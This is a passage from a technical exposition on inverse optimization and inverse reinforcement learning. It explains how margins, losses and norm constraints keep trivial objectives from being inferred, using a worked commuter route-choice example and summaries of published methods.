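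The problem also arises in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026), which studies how an attacker could reconstruct a hidden prediction model from the decisions it leads to. The paper's convex formulation needs an added constraint to keep it from returning a zero matrix.

### Losses that do not shrink

Another option is to measure misfit in units of the decision. The *predictability loss* is the squared distance between the observed decision and the nearest decision that is optimal under the candidate objective. Multiplying the weights by a positive constant does not change it. Under (1, 5), the predicted route is B. Route A is 10 minutes and $3 away from B, so a day on A has a loss of 10² + 3² = 109. A day on C has a loss of 15² + 2² = 229. The average for data set 2 is 169.

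The loss is zero at (0, 0) because every route is optimal there, so the observed one is always among the predictions. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that, for convex problems, the predictability loss and the suboptimality loss are each zero exactly when the objective makes the observed decision optimal, which a trivial objective always does. The predictability loss is much harder to minimize in general than the suboptimality loss.

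Ties also lower this loss. With the weights (2, 15), which value time at $8 an hour, B and C tie, so days on C have no loss and the average for data set 2 falls to 54.5. No other value of time fits as well, so the best fit among non-negative weights other than zero is a degenerate objective, though the comparison depends on treating a minute and a dollar as equal distances.

Allowing for imperfect agents lets more uninformative objectives fit the data perfectly. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues define a *bounded rationality loss*, which ignores the first δ of suboptimality because the agent may accept a decision that is within δ of the best. If δ is 1, the weights (0.1, 0.5) fit data sets 2 and 3 perfectly, since no day has a loss above 0.5. Any other pair of weights also fits perfectly if it is scaled down enough, even a pair that makes the commuter enjoy delay. A tolerance is therefore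 meaningful only if the scale of the objective is fixed. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues fix the total reward at 1 for this reason and warn that the tolerances have to change if the scale does.

Human feedback can also make a trivial reward the best fit when people disagree. Kim, Zhang and colleagues consider people who say which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) they prefer. A reward's error on a comparison is the rejected trajectory's reward minus the preferred trajectory's reward. If two people disagree about the same pair, a reward that separates the trajectories by 3 has an error of −3 on one judgement and 3 on the other. Minimizing the largest error makes the two trajectories' rewards equal, and enough disagreements of this kind can lead to a reward of zero everywhere. To avoid this, their method allows some error on each comparison.

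### A commuter who likes delay

Data set 2, with route A on one day and route C on another, shows what can happen if the analyst simply forbids zero. Both routes have to be optimal, so they must have equal costs:

20t + 6m = 45t + m, which gives m = 5t.

Route A must also cost no more than B, so 20t + 6m ≤ 30t + 3m, or 3m ≤ 10t. Substituting m = 5t gives 15t ≤ 10t, which holds only if t is zero or negative. With non-negative weights, the only solution is therefore (0, 0), as before.

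If the weights can have either sign, (−1, −5) and its positive multiples also fit. The weighted sum of time and money, which the commuter minimizes, is then −50 for routes A and C and −45 for route B. This commuter likes spending time and money, is indifferent between A and C, and avoids B because it is the most economical compromise. The commuter would switch to a fourth route that took an hour and cost $10. A solver that allows either sign and requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 would return (−1/6, −5/6) as a perfect fit.

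The signs of the weights reveal the problem, but an analyst might miss it because the ratio is still 1/5, which implies a plausible $12 an hour. There are much more ordinary explanations. For example, the commuter could have been in a hurry on one day, with a value of time above $18 an hour, and short of money on the other, with a value below $8, which no single pair of weights can represent.

The perverse fit is also fragile, because the average trip in data set 2 lies exactly on the edge of the triangle between A and C. One morning on route B would move the average inside the triangle, and then only the zero objective would fit.

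### Three kinds of inverse problem

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify the possible outcomes for IRL with finitely many states and actions. In their setting, the reward R depends only on the state, and the expert takes one fixed action in each state. For each state i and alternative action a, they define a vector F with one entry per state. The product F·R is the expected value of the next state under the expert's action minus its expected value under a, where value is calculated assuming the expert's policy is followed from the next state on. The expert is optimal when F·R ≥ 0 for all of these vectors.

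If each vector is a point in space, a suitable reward corresponds to a flat surface through the origin that has all the points on one side or on the surface itself. This gives three regimes:

- In Regime 1 the origin is inside the region that the points enclose, and no non-zero reward makes the expert optimal.
- In Regime 2 the origin is on the boundary of that region. Some non-zero rewards make the expert optimal, but every one of them leaves the expert's action tied with an alternative somewhere.
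- In Regime 3 the origin is outside the region, and some reward makes the expert strictly optimal.

A constant reward always passes, even if it is non-zero. When every state has the same reward, it makes no difference which state comes next, so F·R = 0 for every vector. The classification works if "non-zero" means "non-constant" and the geometry excludes the direction of the constant rewards.

Small examples with two actions in each state show all three regimes. An expert who goes from state 1 to state 2 and stays there is in Regime 3, because any reward that is higher in state 2 makes this strictly best. An expert who stays wherever it starts is in Regime 1, because staying in state 1 requires R(1) ≥ R(2) and staying in state 2 requires R(2) ≥ R(1), so only constant rewards satisfy both. This expert never varies its behaviour, and a reward for the action of staying would easily explain it,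 but rewards that depend only on the state cannot.

Regime 2 arises if we add a state 3, from which the agent can stay or move to state 1, and the expert stays everywhere. The conditions are now R(1) = R(2) and R(3) ≥ R(1). The reward (0, 0, 1) satisfies them and is not constant, but like every other reward that fits, it leaves staying and switching tied in states 1 and 2.

The commuter's records divide in the same way when the weights can have either sign. Some weights that fit data set 1 make route B strictly best. Only weights that tie A with C fit data set 2, and only zero weights fit data set 3.

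Komanduru and Honorio warn that errors in the estimated transition probabilities can easily move a Regime 2 problem into Regime 1 or Regime 3. In the three-state example, suppose the analyst wrongly estimates that switching from state 1 leads to state 3 one time in a hundred. Only constant rewards then fit, so the expert appears to want nothing. If the analyst instead estimates that staying in state 1 leads to state 3 one time in a hundred, the reward (−0.9, 0.05, 10) makes staying strictly best in every state, and the same expert appears to have clear preferences. According to Komanduru and Honorio, a guaranteed answer in Regime 2 would require infinitely many samples. In Regime 3 a finite number is enough, but their bound on that number grows with the inverse square of the largest gap that a reward of fixed size can create between the expert's actions and the alternatives.

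## What does requiring a margin do?

The zero objective is consistent with any observed decision because it makes all the alternatives equally good. Requiring a margin means that the observed decision must beat each alternative by a positive amount, which rules out the zero objective and every other trivial one. The analyst must also choose the size of the margin for each alternative, and different choices give different objectives.

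### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell did not fix a margin in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They looked for the reward with the largest total margin. Their basic setting is the one from the previous section: the reward R depends only on the state, and F(s,a)·R is the advantage, in expected next-state value, of the expert's action over an alternative action a. Their program is

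maximize Σₛ minₐ F(s,a)·R − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to F(s,a)·R ≥ 0 for every s and a, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s.

The first sum adds up, over the states, the gap between the expert's action and the next best one. Each gap assumes the agent deviates once and then returns to the expert's policy. The constraints keep the expert's policy optimal. Without the bound R_max, the program would have no finite solution, since doubling a reward doubles all its gaps. The L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, favours rewards that are zero in most states.

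Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, rewrite this as a standard convex problem that a few lines of Python can solve. They also prove that the reward collapses to zero once λ reaches a certain level. The total gap and the penalty both double when the reward doubles. If some reward has a total gap larger than its penalty, the program scales it up until it hits the bound. If no reward does, zero is optimal. The critical λ is therefore the largest total gap that any reward achieves per unit of its absolute size. The constraints can lower this critical value but not raise it.

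A small example shows what happens on the way to the collapse. An expert passes through four rooms with two doors each. In three of them, the doors lead to X and Y, and the expert goes to X. In the fourth, they lead to Y and Z, and the expert goes to Y. All the doors out of X, Y and Z lead to the same place, so the difference in value between two of them is just the difference in their rewards x, y and z. The total gap is

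3(x − y) + (y − z) = 3x − 2y − z.

With R_max = 1, the program gives these rewards:

| Penalty λ | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| between 1.5 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert chose Y over Z, but Y and Z are tied at every penalty level. Lowering y adds to the gap in three rooms and subtracts from it in one, so the program lowers y at the expense of the fourth room. The resulting objective is degenerate, even though the program is meant to separate the expert's policy from the others.

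The same thing probably happened in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They took the optimal policy for a 16 × 16 grid, where each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction, and solved the program with λ = 2 and R_max = 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. Since the constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state, another action should tie with it in the remaining 6%, apart from any rounding by the solver.

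Zhu and colleagues recommend a λ just below the critical level because it gives the simplest reward, which in the example is a reward for X only. They regard R_max as a free choice because it does not affect which states have non-zero rewards. It does determine the size of those rewards, and in the first row of the table every reward is either the minimum or the maximum allowed.

A total gap doesn't help when the expert's behaviour is inconsistent. In Zhu and colleagues' example, an agent chases a reward around a 48 × 48 grid, and the reward moves each time the agent collects it. The agent heads in different directions from the same square at different times, and they warn that solving the program directly will probably return zero. They instead cut the record whenever the reward moves and fit a separate reward to each piece, using only the states the agent visited. This requires knowing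 the cutting points, which they supply in their example.

### A margin in every state

Komanduru and Honorio require a gap of at least 1 for every state and alternative action, and then choose the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values:

minimize Σₛ |R(s)| subject to F(s,a)·R ≥ 1 for every s and a.

The margin of 1 is arbitrary, because any reward with positive gaps everywhere meets it after enough scaling. In the rooms example, the solution is x = 1, y = 0 and z = −1, which is consistent with all the expert's choices.

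Keeping the reward small makes it more robust to errors in the transition probabilities. If each entry of F is off by at most ε, the true gap is at least 1 − ε Σ|R(s)|, so the expert remains optimal as long as Σ|R(s)| is below 1/ε. An analyst can check this condition after solving the program. Komanduru and Honorio also show that the condition must hold if ε is at most half of β, where β is the smallest gap under the best reward whose absolute values sum to 1.

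They tested both programs on randomly generated processes, thirty with 5 states and 5 actions and thirty with 7 of each, and estimated the transition probabilities from samples. They then checked whether each recovered reward made the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities. Their own program succeeded in almost all trials once it had about as many samples as their theory required, and Ng and Russell's program did far worse. The example with the rooms suggests that this is because the total-gap program can leave a tie, which the slightest error in the estimates can break in favor of the wrong action. The tests used a discount factor of 0.1, so they provide little evidence about problems in which distant consequences matter.

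A drawback of the stricter requirement is that Komanduru and Honorio's program has no solution if every reward that fits the expert leaves a tie somewhere. They call this case Regime 2.

### Imitation without the expert's reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use a margin to learn a task rather than to identify the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is close to zero.

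At that point, some mixture of the listed policies has nearly the same expected features as the expert. Because the weight vector has length at most 1, the mixture earns nearly the same reward as the expert under any permitted weights, including the true ones. Abbeel and Ng can therefore guarantee performance close to the expert's, but they concede that the algorithm may never find the expert's reward.

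In data set 3, only the zero weights make the average trip as good as each of the three routes. So once all three routes are on the list, the widest margin is zero, and only the zero weights achieve it. The algorithm stops there. The mixture that matches the average trip is 20% A, 60% B and 20% C, which imitates the commuter perfectly even though the objective is trivial.

### How large should the margin be?

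In data set 1, the commuter takes route B every day. If B has to beat each alternative by at least 1, the requirements are

3m − 10t ≥ 1 against route A, and 15t − 2m ≥ 1 against route C.

The smallest weights that satisfy both are t = 0.2 and m = 1, which imply a value of time of $12 an hour. Routes A and C then cost 10 each and B costs 9. Raising the margin from 1 to 5 multiplies both weights by five, to t = 1 and m = 5, so the value of time stays the same.

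The $12 an hour comes from the two routes that the commuter never takes. Equal margins make A and C equally bad, which happens when the 25-minute difference in their travel times is worth the $5 difference in their costs. If B cost $3.50, the consistent range would shrink from $8–$18 to $10–$15 an hour, but equal margins would still give $12.

Equal margins also give too much weight to alternatives that hardly differ from the observed decision. Suppose route D takes 31 minutes and costs $3, so it is one minute slower than B and otherwise the same. The commuter's preference for B over D shows only that time has some value, so it does not narrow the range. But a margin of 1 requires t ≥ 1, because D is only a minute longer. The smallest weights become t = 1 and m = 11/3, and the inferred value of time rises to $16.36 an hour.

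Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich avoided this in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) by requiring larger margins against policies that differ more from the expert's. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, summarize the method as making the teacher's example cheaper than any other policy by a *loss-scaled* margin. The loss measures how unlike the example a policy is, for instance by counting the places that one visits and the other does not. The constraints are

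cost of the example + loss of the policy ≤ cost of the policy, for every policy.

A planning problem may have a huge number of policies, but if the constraint holds for the policy with the lowest cost minus loss, it holds for all of them. An ordinary planner can find that policy after the loss is subtracted from the costs. A learning algorithm can then adjust the weights to lower the example's cost and raise that policy's cost, and repeat.

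For the commuter, the analyst could use the difference in minutes as the loss. B then has to beat A by 10 and C by 15, and the solution is t = 2.6 and m = 12, or $13 an hour. Route D needs a margin of only 1, which these weights already provide, so it no longer affects the answer. But the analyst could just as well use the difference in dollars, or a combination of the two.

| Required margin | (t, m) | Value of time per hour |
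|---|---|---|
| 1 for each alternative | (0.2, 1) | $12.00 |
| Difference in minutes | (2.6, 12) | $13.00 |
| Difference in dollars | (0.48, 2.6) | $11.08 |
| Straight-line distance, time in minutes | (2.65, 12.32) | $12.91 |
| Straight-line distance, time in hours | (0.48, 2.61) | $11.09 |

All these figures come from the same record, "route B every day". Using the difference in minutes as the margin gives the midpoint of the consistent range in dollars per hour, which is $13, halfway between $8 and $18. Using the difference in dollars gives the midpoint of the same range in minutes per dollar, which runs from 3⅓ to 7½. In the last two rows, the margin is √(minutes² + dollars²) or √(hours² + dollars²). The gaps in minutes are much larger than the gaps in dollars, so the first of these gives a result close to $13. When time is measured in hours, the gaps in dollars are the larger ones, so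 the second gives a result close to the one from the difference in dollars.

### The centre of the consistent set

The last two rows of the table are both *incenters*, which Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues define as the direction in the consistent set that is furthest, by angle, from the set's boundary. Every point on the boundary ties the observed decision with an alternative, so the incenter stays as far as possible from ties. To find it, an analyst solves

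minimize ‖c‖ subject to c·(x − x̂) ≥ ‖x − x̂‖ for every alternative x,

where the bars denote ordinary length. The margin is the distance between the two decisions, or between their features if the cost is a weighted sum of features.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues justify choosing the incenter by its robustness to errors in the data. Each face of the consistent set comes from comparing an observed decision with an alternative, so an error in the record tilts a face, and the incenter is the point that stays inside the set under the largest tilt. They also show that, with a suitable cost, their program is equivalent to maximum margin planning when the distance is the Hamming distance, which counts the entries in which two decisions differ. If the commuter's decision is a list of three entries with a 1 for the chosen route and 0 for the others, any two routes differ in two entries, so all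 the margins are equal and the result is again $12 an hour.

Angles depend on units, so the incenter is $12.91 with time in minutes and $11.09 with time in hours. The consistent range is $8 to $18 in both cases.

Besbes and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, the *circumcenter*. It is the direction whose largest angle to any objective in the consistent set is as small as possible. According to Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, it protects against the worst-case true objective rather than the worst-case data. Besbes and colleagues showed that it minimizes the worst-case *regret* when the true objective could be anywhere in the consistent set. Regret is how much worse the agent does, by the true objective, when it follows the inferred one.

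With two weights, the consistent set is a wedge, and the incenter and circumcenter both lie on the line that bisects it. With three or more weights, they can differ, and the circumcenter can end up on the boundary. For example, if a cross-section of the set is a triangle with one very wide angle, the smallest circle that covers it has its centre on the longest side, so the observed decision only ties with an alternative under the circumcenter's weights. The circumcenter is also hard to compute, because even finding the worst-case true weights for a given candidate is NP-hard in general, whereas finding the incenter is a convex problem.

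Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven ways to choose from the consistent set. Their simulated agent made six yes-or-no decisions under four constraints, and its costs were random numbers between 0 and 1. They ran the comparison with ten sets of costs, inferring each set from up to 100 observations and testing the result on 100 others.

| Method | How it chooses | Total time in seconds |
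|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Any consistent costs of a fixed size | 69 |
| Incenter | Furthest from the boundary | 98 |
| Cutting plane | An earlier algorithm that adds violated comparisons as it finds them | 206 |
| Predictability loss | Smallest distance between predicted and observed decisions | 236 |
| Ellipsoidal incenter | Like the incenter, but with a stretched cone | 915 |
| Circumcenter | Smallest worst-case angle to the truth | 1,323 |
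| Ellipsoidal circumcenter | Like the circumcenter, but with a stretched cone | 1,345 |

The incenter and the two ellipsoidal methods were about equally accurate and clearly beat the other four at recovering the costs and predicting new decisions. The incenter was at least nine times as fast as either ellipsoidal method. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that these three did well because they choose from the interior of the set. The circumcenter has the better worst-case guarantee but was not among the three.

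The test favors methods that require a margin. Its costs are random numbers from a continuous range, so two decisions almost never tie under the true objective, and a method is right to avoid ties. The agent's decisions also had no errors.

### Records that contradict themselves

When no non-zero objective fits the whole record, the margin constraints have no solution. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues relax them with the *augmented suboptimality loss*:

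ℓ(c) = max { c·x̂ − c·x + d(x̂, x) : x in X },

where d(x̂, x) is the required margin. Without d, this is the ordinary suboptimality loss. With d, the loss at zero is the largest required margin instead of 0, so an analyst who minimizes it no longer gets zero automatically. The analyst usually adds a small penalty on the size of c, which keeps the weights from growing without limit.

Requiring a margin is enough to recover a sensible objective from some noisy records. Suppose an agent on the unit square chooses (0.01, 0.5), just inside the left edge. Only the zero cost fits this choice exactly. With the straight-line distance as the margin and a negligible penalty, the augmented loss is smallest at the cost (0.61, 0), which correctly describes an agent who wants less of x₁. If the agent chooses the centre of the square, zero is still the best fit, because any other cost raises the loss at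 one of the corners.

The zero vector is also the unique best fit to data set 2, which has route A on one day and route C on another, so the margin does not exclude it. With a margin of 1, the loss is at least 1 + cost(A) − cost(C) on the first day and at least 1 + cost(C) − cost(A) on the second. The costs cancel, so the total is at least 2 for every objective, and the zero vector achieves exactly 2. Any other non-negative weights give a total of at least 2 + 5t + m, because cost(B) is below the average of cost(A) and cost(C).

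If the margin is the difference in minutes, the total loss is at least 50. Zero weights achieve this minimum, and so do the weights (2.6, 12), with a loss of 20 on the first day and 30 on the second. The loss is therefore the same for an indifferent commuter as for one who values time at $13 an hour, and adding any penalty on the size of the weights makes zero the only minimizer.

Data set 3 has a different outcome. When the options are the same every day and the margin is 1, a simple rule determines whether zero is the best fit. Let p be the share of days on which the agent chooses the option that is cheapest under a candidate objective, and let g be the amount by which that option beats the next cheapest. The loss is at least 1 − g on those days and at least 1 + g on the others, so the average is at least

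p(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 + g) = 1 + g(1 − 2p).

The zero objective has an average loss of exactly 1. Another objective can do better only if p is more than one half, meaning the agent chooses one option on most days. In data set 3 the commuter takes B on 60% of days, and the weights (0.2, 1) give the minimum average loss, 0.8, so the analyst gets the same $12 an hour as from data set 1. If the share of B fell to 45%, with the rest split equally between A and C, the zero objective would have the minimum loss instead.

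Requiring a margin thus means treating the commuter's days on A and C as mistakes. This can work for an agent who usually picks the same option, but a commuter who divides the days more evenly appears to have no preference among the options.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues also tested the augmented loss on noisy simulated data. The agent now made ten yes-or-no decisions under eight constraints. Its costs lay between −1 and 1, and before each observation they added a random error to them with a standard deviation of 0.05. The augmented loss and its ellipsoidal version predicted new decisions better than the ordinary suboptimality loss with a fixed size, the cutting-plane method and the predictability loss. The augmented loss took 241 seconds, against 6,192 for the predictability loss. Because the errors were small, the observations were mostly consistent with each other. The agent's options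 also changed from one observation to the next, unlike the commuter's.

### Beating a baseline

A margin against every alternative can be more than an analyst needs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues start from their estimate of the feasible reward set and pick the reward with the largest gap between the expert and a single policy that is known to be poor:

maximize r·(d̂ − d_base) over the feasible rewards,

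where d_base is the occupancy measure of the poor policy. They suggest a policy that chooses actions at random, since this is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions are equally good. Every trivial reward has a gap of zero, so the method avoids them whenever some feasible reward has a positive gap.

The experiments used random processes with 10 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The first action gave a reward of 1.0 and the second 0.9, so the two were hard to tell apart. Error was the distance between the best policy under the inferred reward and the truly best policy, measured over 200 trials for each sample size. The method was generally more accurate than a maximum likelihood method that assumes a particular form of random choice. Tightening the tolerance on the expert's optimality improved accuracy, as did adding human comparisons of trajectories. Comparisons that included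 how much better one trajectory was helped more than those that only identified the better one, because they impose a strict gap between the two.

The same rule does not avoid ties for the commuter in data set 1, with one weight on minutes (t) and one on dollars (m). A commuter who picks routes at random has an average trip of 31⅔ minutes and $3.33, so the gap between this and route B is (5t + m)/3. If the weights have to sum to 1, the gap is largest at the largest t in the consistent set, which corresponds to $18 an hour, where A and B tie. If time is measured in hours, the rule gives $8 an hour, where B and C tie. The rule gives $8 with a baseline of always taking A and $18 with a baseline of always taking C, whether time is in minutes or hours.

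This happens because the gap is linear in the weights. A linear function over a region with flat sides is largest at a corner, and the corners of the commuter's consistent set are the two objectives with ties. If the analyst instead infers a separate reward between −1 and 1 for each route, B gets 1 and A and C both get −1, so B is strictly best. But A and C get equal rewards only because the method pushes both down to the lower bound.

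Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues extend the approach to several imperfect demonstrators. The analyst specifies how far each demonstrator may be from optimal and keeps the rewards that satisfy all these limits. A constant reward always satisfies them, because no demonstrator is suboptimal under it, and their normalization does not exclude it. They therefore choose the reward with the largest gap between the average demonstrator and a baseline. For a language model, they suggest the model before fine-tuning as a natural baseline.

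In one experiment, an agent had to reach a corner of a 20 × 20 grid that contained 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. The best policy under the true reward fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward by an average of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall decreased only from 0.564 to 0.550. A constant reward would have a shortfall of 0, because it makes every policy optimal. A low shortfall therefore shows that the inferred reward is compatible with the best policy, but not that it separates that policy from the others.

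Their experiment with a language model does not have this weakness. Five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The score was how often the inferred objective ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one. A constant reward would score 0.5. Their method averaged 0.702, and the maximum entropy method averaged 0.323.

### When the tie is real

Any method that requires a strict margin assumes that the agent was not indifferent. Suppose an expert crosses a two-by-two grid from the bottom left to the top right by going right and then up. Going up and then right is just as short, so the two paths are equally good if only the goal carries a reward. A margin of 1 in every state rules out this reward. The expert's next move from either of the other two squares is to the goal, so those squares differ in value only by the difference in their rewards, and the bottom-right square must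 have a reward at least 1 higher than the top-left one. The analyst will therefore infer a preference for going right first, even though the expert may have had none.

A defender of margins can reply that exact ties are rare. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single action is generically optimal in each state, so a policy that mixes actions generally cannot be optimal. Economists who study such choices explain mixed behaviour by assuming that the agent sees something the analyst does not, such as being late for a meeting. On this view, ruling out ties loses little, and the analyst should model the variation in behaviour some other way.

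The reply is weaker for grids and road networks, where equal distances are common, and for records in which the agent switches between options. Suppose a commuter values time at exactly $18 an hour, is indifferent between A and B, and takes each on half of the days. Apart from zero, the only non-negative weights that fit this record exactly are those that value time at $18 an hour, so the consistent set identifies the commuter's preference. With a margin of 1 on each alternative, no weights satisfy the constraints. The average augmented loss is at least 1 for every objective, and the zero objective achieves 1. With any penalty on the size of the weights, the analyst would therefore choose zero and conclude that the commuter is indifferent to time and money.

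## What does fixing the size of the objective do?

Decisions don't depend on the scale of the objective, so an analyst can fix it without ruling out any possible behaviour. Fixing the scale excludes the zero vector, the only one that cannot be rescaled to the chosen size.

A *norm* measures the size of the objective's weights. The usual choices are the sum of the absolute values, the ordinary (Euclidean) length and the largest absolute value. For the weights (−1, −5), these are 6, about 5.1 and 5. Analysts use norms in three kinds of constraint.

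- The norm must equal 1.
- The norm must be at most 1.
- The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1.

An upper limit on the norm does not exclude zero on its own. An analyst who minimizes the suboptimality loss under that limit still gets zero whenever no other objective fits exactly. The limit works only when the analyst maximizes something that grows with the objective. In data set 1, where the commuter takes route B every day, suppose the analyst chooses non-negative weights that sum to at most 1 to maximize the smaller of B's two leads, 3m − 10t over A and 15t − 2m over C. Doubling the weights doubles both leads, so the best weights sum to exactly 1. They are t = 1/6 and m = 5/6, or $12 an hour. This reverses the equal-margin problem by fixing the size and maximizing the margin. In data set 2, A has to beat C on one day and C has to beat A on the other. No non-negative weights achieve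 both, so the solver returns zero despite the limit.

### Why equality makes the problem harder

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to 1 do not form a convex set, because the set contains (½, ½) and (−½, −½) but not their midpoint, (0, 0). Convex solvers guarantee the best answer only on convex sets, so analysts cut the problem into convex pieces, solve each one and keep the best result.

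With two weights, this set is the outline of a diamond. Each of its four sides corresponds to one pattern of signs, and the constraint is linear on each side. For example, if t is positive and m is negative, the constraint is t − m = 1. With n weights there are 2ⁿ patterns, or more than a million for 20 weights. The largest-absolute-value norm needs only 2n pieces, because one weight must equal 1 or −1 and the others can lie anywhere between. If the analyst knows that all the costs are non-negative, a single piece is enough, and Chan and colleagues note that the classical inverse problem is then a linear program.

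Elmachtoub and colleagues, in their attack on hidden prediction models, use a split that needs only two convex problems, however many entries the unknown matrix has. In one, the entries must sum to at least 1, and in the other, to at most −1. They then rescale the fitted matrix to a fixed size. They acknowledge that the split misses every matrix whose entries sum to exactly zero, and that rescaling changes the value of the loss.

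The second point matters for objectives whose weights sum to nearly zero. The weights (1, −0.9) sum to 0.1, so they must grow to (10, −9) to sum to 1, and their suboptimality loss grows tenfold. The weights (1, 0.9) shrink by almost half, and so does their loss. If both objectives fit the record exactly, both losses are zero and the scaling has no effect. If the record is noisy, the method favours objectives whose weights have the same sign.

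When the forward problem is linear, analysts can instead split the inverse problem by the faces of the feasible region. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a decision is optimal for some non-zero cost exactly when it lies on a face defined by one of the constraints. A solver can therefore find the best-fitting point on each face and keep the best of these. With 20 variables, 60 constraints and 10,000 observations, this took a median of 45 seconds. A shortcut that fits one point over the whole region and stops if that point lies on a face took 0.89 seconds. The point lay on a face in all 530 runs.

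The simulated observations were scattered evenly around a corner, so their average tended to fall outside the feasible region, where the nearest feasible point is on the boundary. If the recorded decisions are always feasible, as the commuter's are, their average can lie inside the region, and the solver then has to go through the faces one by one.

### The nearest side of the feasible region

For a single observed decision x̂ inside the region Gx ≥ h, Chan and colleagues avoid the search with a formula. For each constraint i they compute

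distanceᵢ = (Gᵢ·x̂ − hᵢ) / ‖Gᵢ‖*.

The numerator is the slack in the constraint, and the denominator is the size of the row Gᵢ in the dual of the norm that measures distance. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry. If distance is the largest absolute change, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries. Euclidean length is its own dual. The inferred cost is the row with the smallest distance, divided by the sum of its absolute entries.

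No non-zero cost makes an interior decision optimal, so the formula moves the decision to the nearest *facet*, or flat side. The cost that makes the whole facet optimal is its *normal*, the direction perpendicular to it.

The nearest facet depends on the norm. Suppose a cook buys x₁ kilograms of beans and x₂ kilograms of rice, and must buy at least 4 kilograms in total. We observe the cook buying 2 kilograms of beans and 4.5 kilograms of rice.

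| Facet | Inferred cost | Sum of changes | Euclidean | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No beans | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No rice | (0, 1) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Exactly 4 kg in total | (½, ½) | 2.5 | 1.77 | 1.25 |

An analyst who adds up the changes concludes that the cook avoids beans and doesn't mind how much rice there is. An analyst who uses either of the other two norms concludes that the cook dislikes both equally. If the beans are recorded in pounds and the rice is kept in kilograms, the distance to "no beans" becomes about 4.4. The third facet is still 2.5 away, since the cook can reach it by cutting the rice alone. The analyst who adds up the changes now also concludes that the cook dislikes both foods, though the purchase is the same.

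Fixing the size of c does not affect which facet is chosen here, because distances between decisions do not depend on the scale of the cost. It matters when the analyst minimizes the suboptimality loss, which does depend on that scale. Chan and colleagues show that if the absolute costs must sum to 1, the best cost is again a facet's normal, and its loss is the facet's slack divided by the sum of the absolute entries in its row. The "largest change" column gives these values. A different norm would divide the slack by a different number and could select another facet.

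### Eight dollars or eighteen

This rule also covers the commuter's records, because the average loss over a record is the loss of the average trip. The best-fitting weights are therefore the normal to one side of the triangle that the three routes form. The table gives the average suboptimality loss for each side after scaling the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1.

| Side | (t, m) before scaling | Meaning | Data set 2, minutes | Data set 2, hours | Data set 3, minutes | Data set 3, hours |
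|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | (3, 10) | $18 an hour | 0.96 | 0.066 | 0.38 | 0.026 |
| B–C | (2, 15) | $8 an hour | 0.74 | 0.093 | 0.29 | 0.037 |
| A–C | (−1, −5) | Likes delay and expense | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.046 |

If the weights must be non-negative, only the first two rows are available. Both records then give $8 an hour when the analyst measures time in minutes and $18 when the analyst measures it in hours.

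The average trip in data set 2 takes 2.5 minutes longer than route B and costs $0.50 more, so the loss is 2.5t + 0.5m as long as B is the cheapest route. With t + m fixed at 1, the loss falls as weight moves to the feature with the smaller coefficient. When time is measured in minutes, that feature is money, so the value of time drops until B ties with C at $8. Below $8, route C becomes the cheapest and the loss rises again. When time is measured in hours, the extra 2.5 minutes become 0.042, so weight moves to time until B ties with A at $18. If time were measured in five-minute blocks, both coefficients would be 0.5 and every value of time from $8 to $18 would fit equally well.

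The share of days on B hardly matters. A commuter who took B on 98% of days, and A and C on 1% each, would also appear to value time at $8 an hour if time is measured in minutes and $18 an hour if it is measured in hours. Those two days in a hundred are enough to move the estimate from the middle of the range to one end, and which end depends on the units.

If the weights can take either sign, the perverse fit to data set 2 has zero loss under every norm and in every unit of time. The split used by Elmachtoub and colleagues does not help, because the problem with a sum of at least 1 gives $8 an hour with a loss of 0.74, while the one with a sum of at most −1 gives the perverse weights with zero loss. For data set 3, the perverse side is the furthest away, but it would become the nearest if B were chosen on fewer than about 46% of days, with A and C chosen equally often on the rest.

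Chan and colleagues propose a measure of fit modelled on the R² of regression. It is 1 minus the ratio of the distance to the nearest facet to the average distance to all the facets. It is 0 at the centre of a square, where all the facets are equally far away. Data set 3 scores only 0.25 in minutes, which suggests that the $8 estimate is weak. Data set 2 scores a perfect 1 because an objective that rewards delay fits it exactly. The score cannot replace a judgement about which signs make sense, and Chan and colleagues treat negative costs as meaningless in their own experiments.

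Dividing the loss by the cost of the best decision removes the dependence on units. Chan and colleagues call this ratio the *relative duality gap*. They compute it with two linear programs, one fixing the total cost of the best decision at 1 and the other at −1, instead of fixing the size of the weights. On data set 3, the average trip costs 4.2% more than the best route at $18 an hour and 4.8% more at $8, whether time is measured in minutes or hours, so the answer is $18 in both units.

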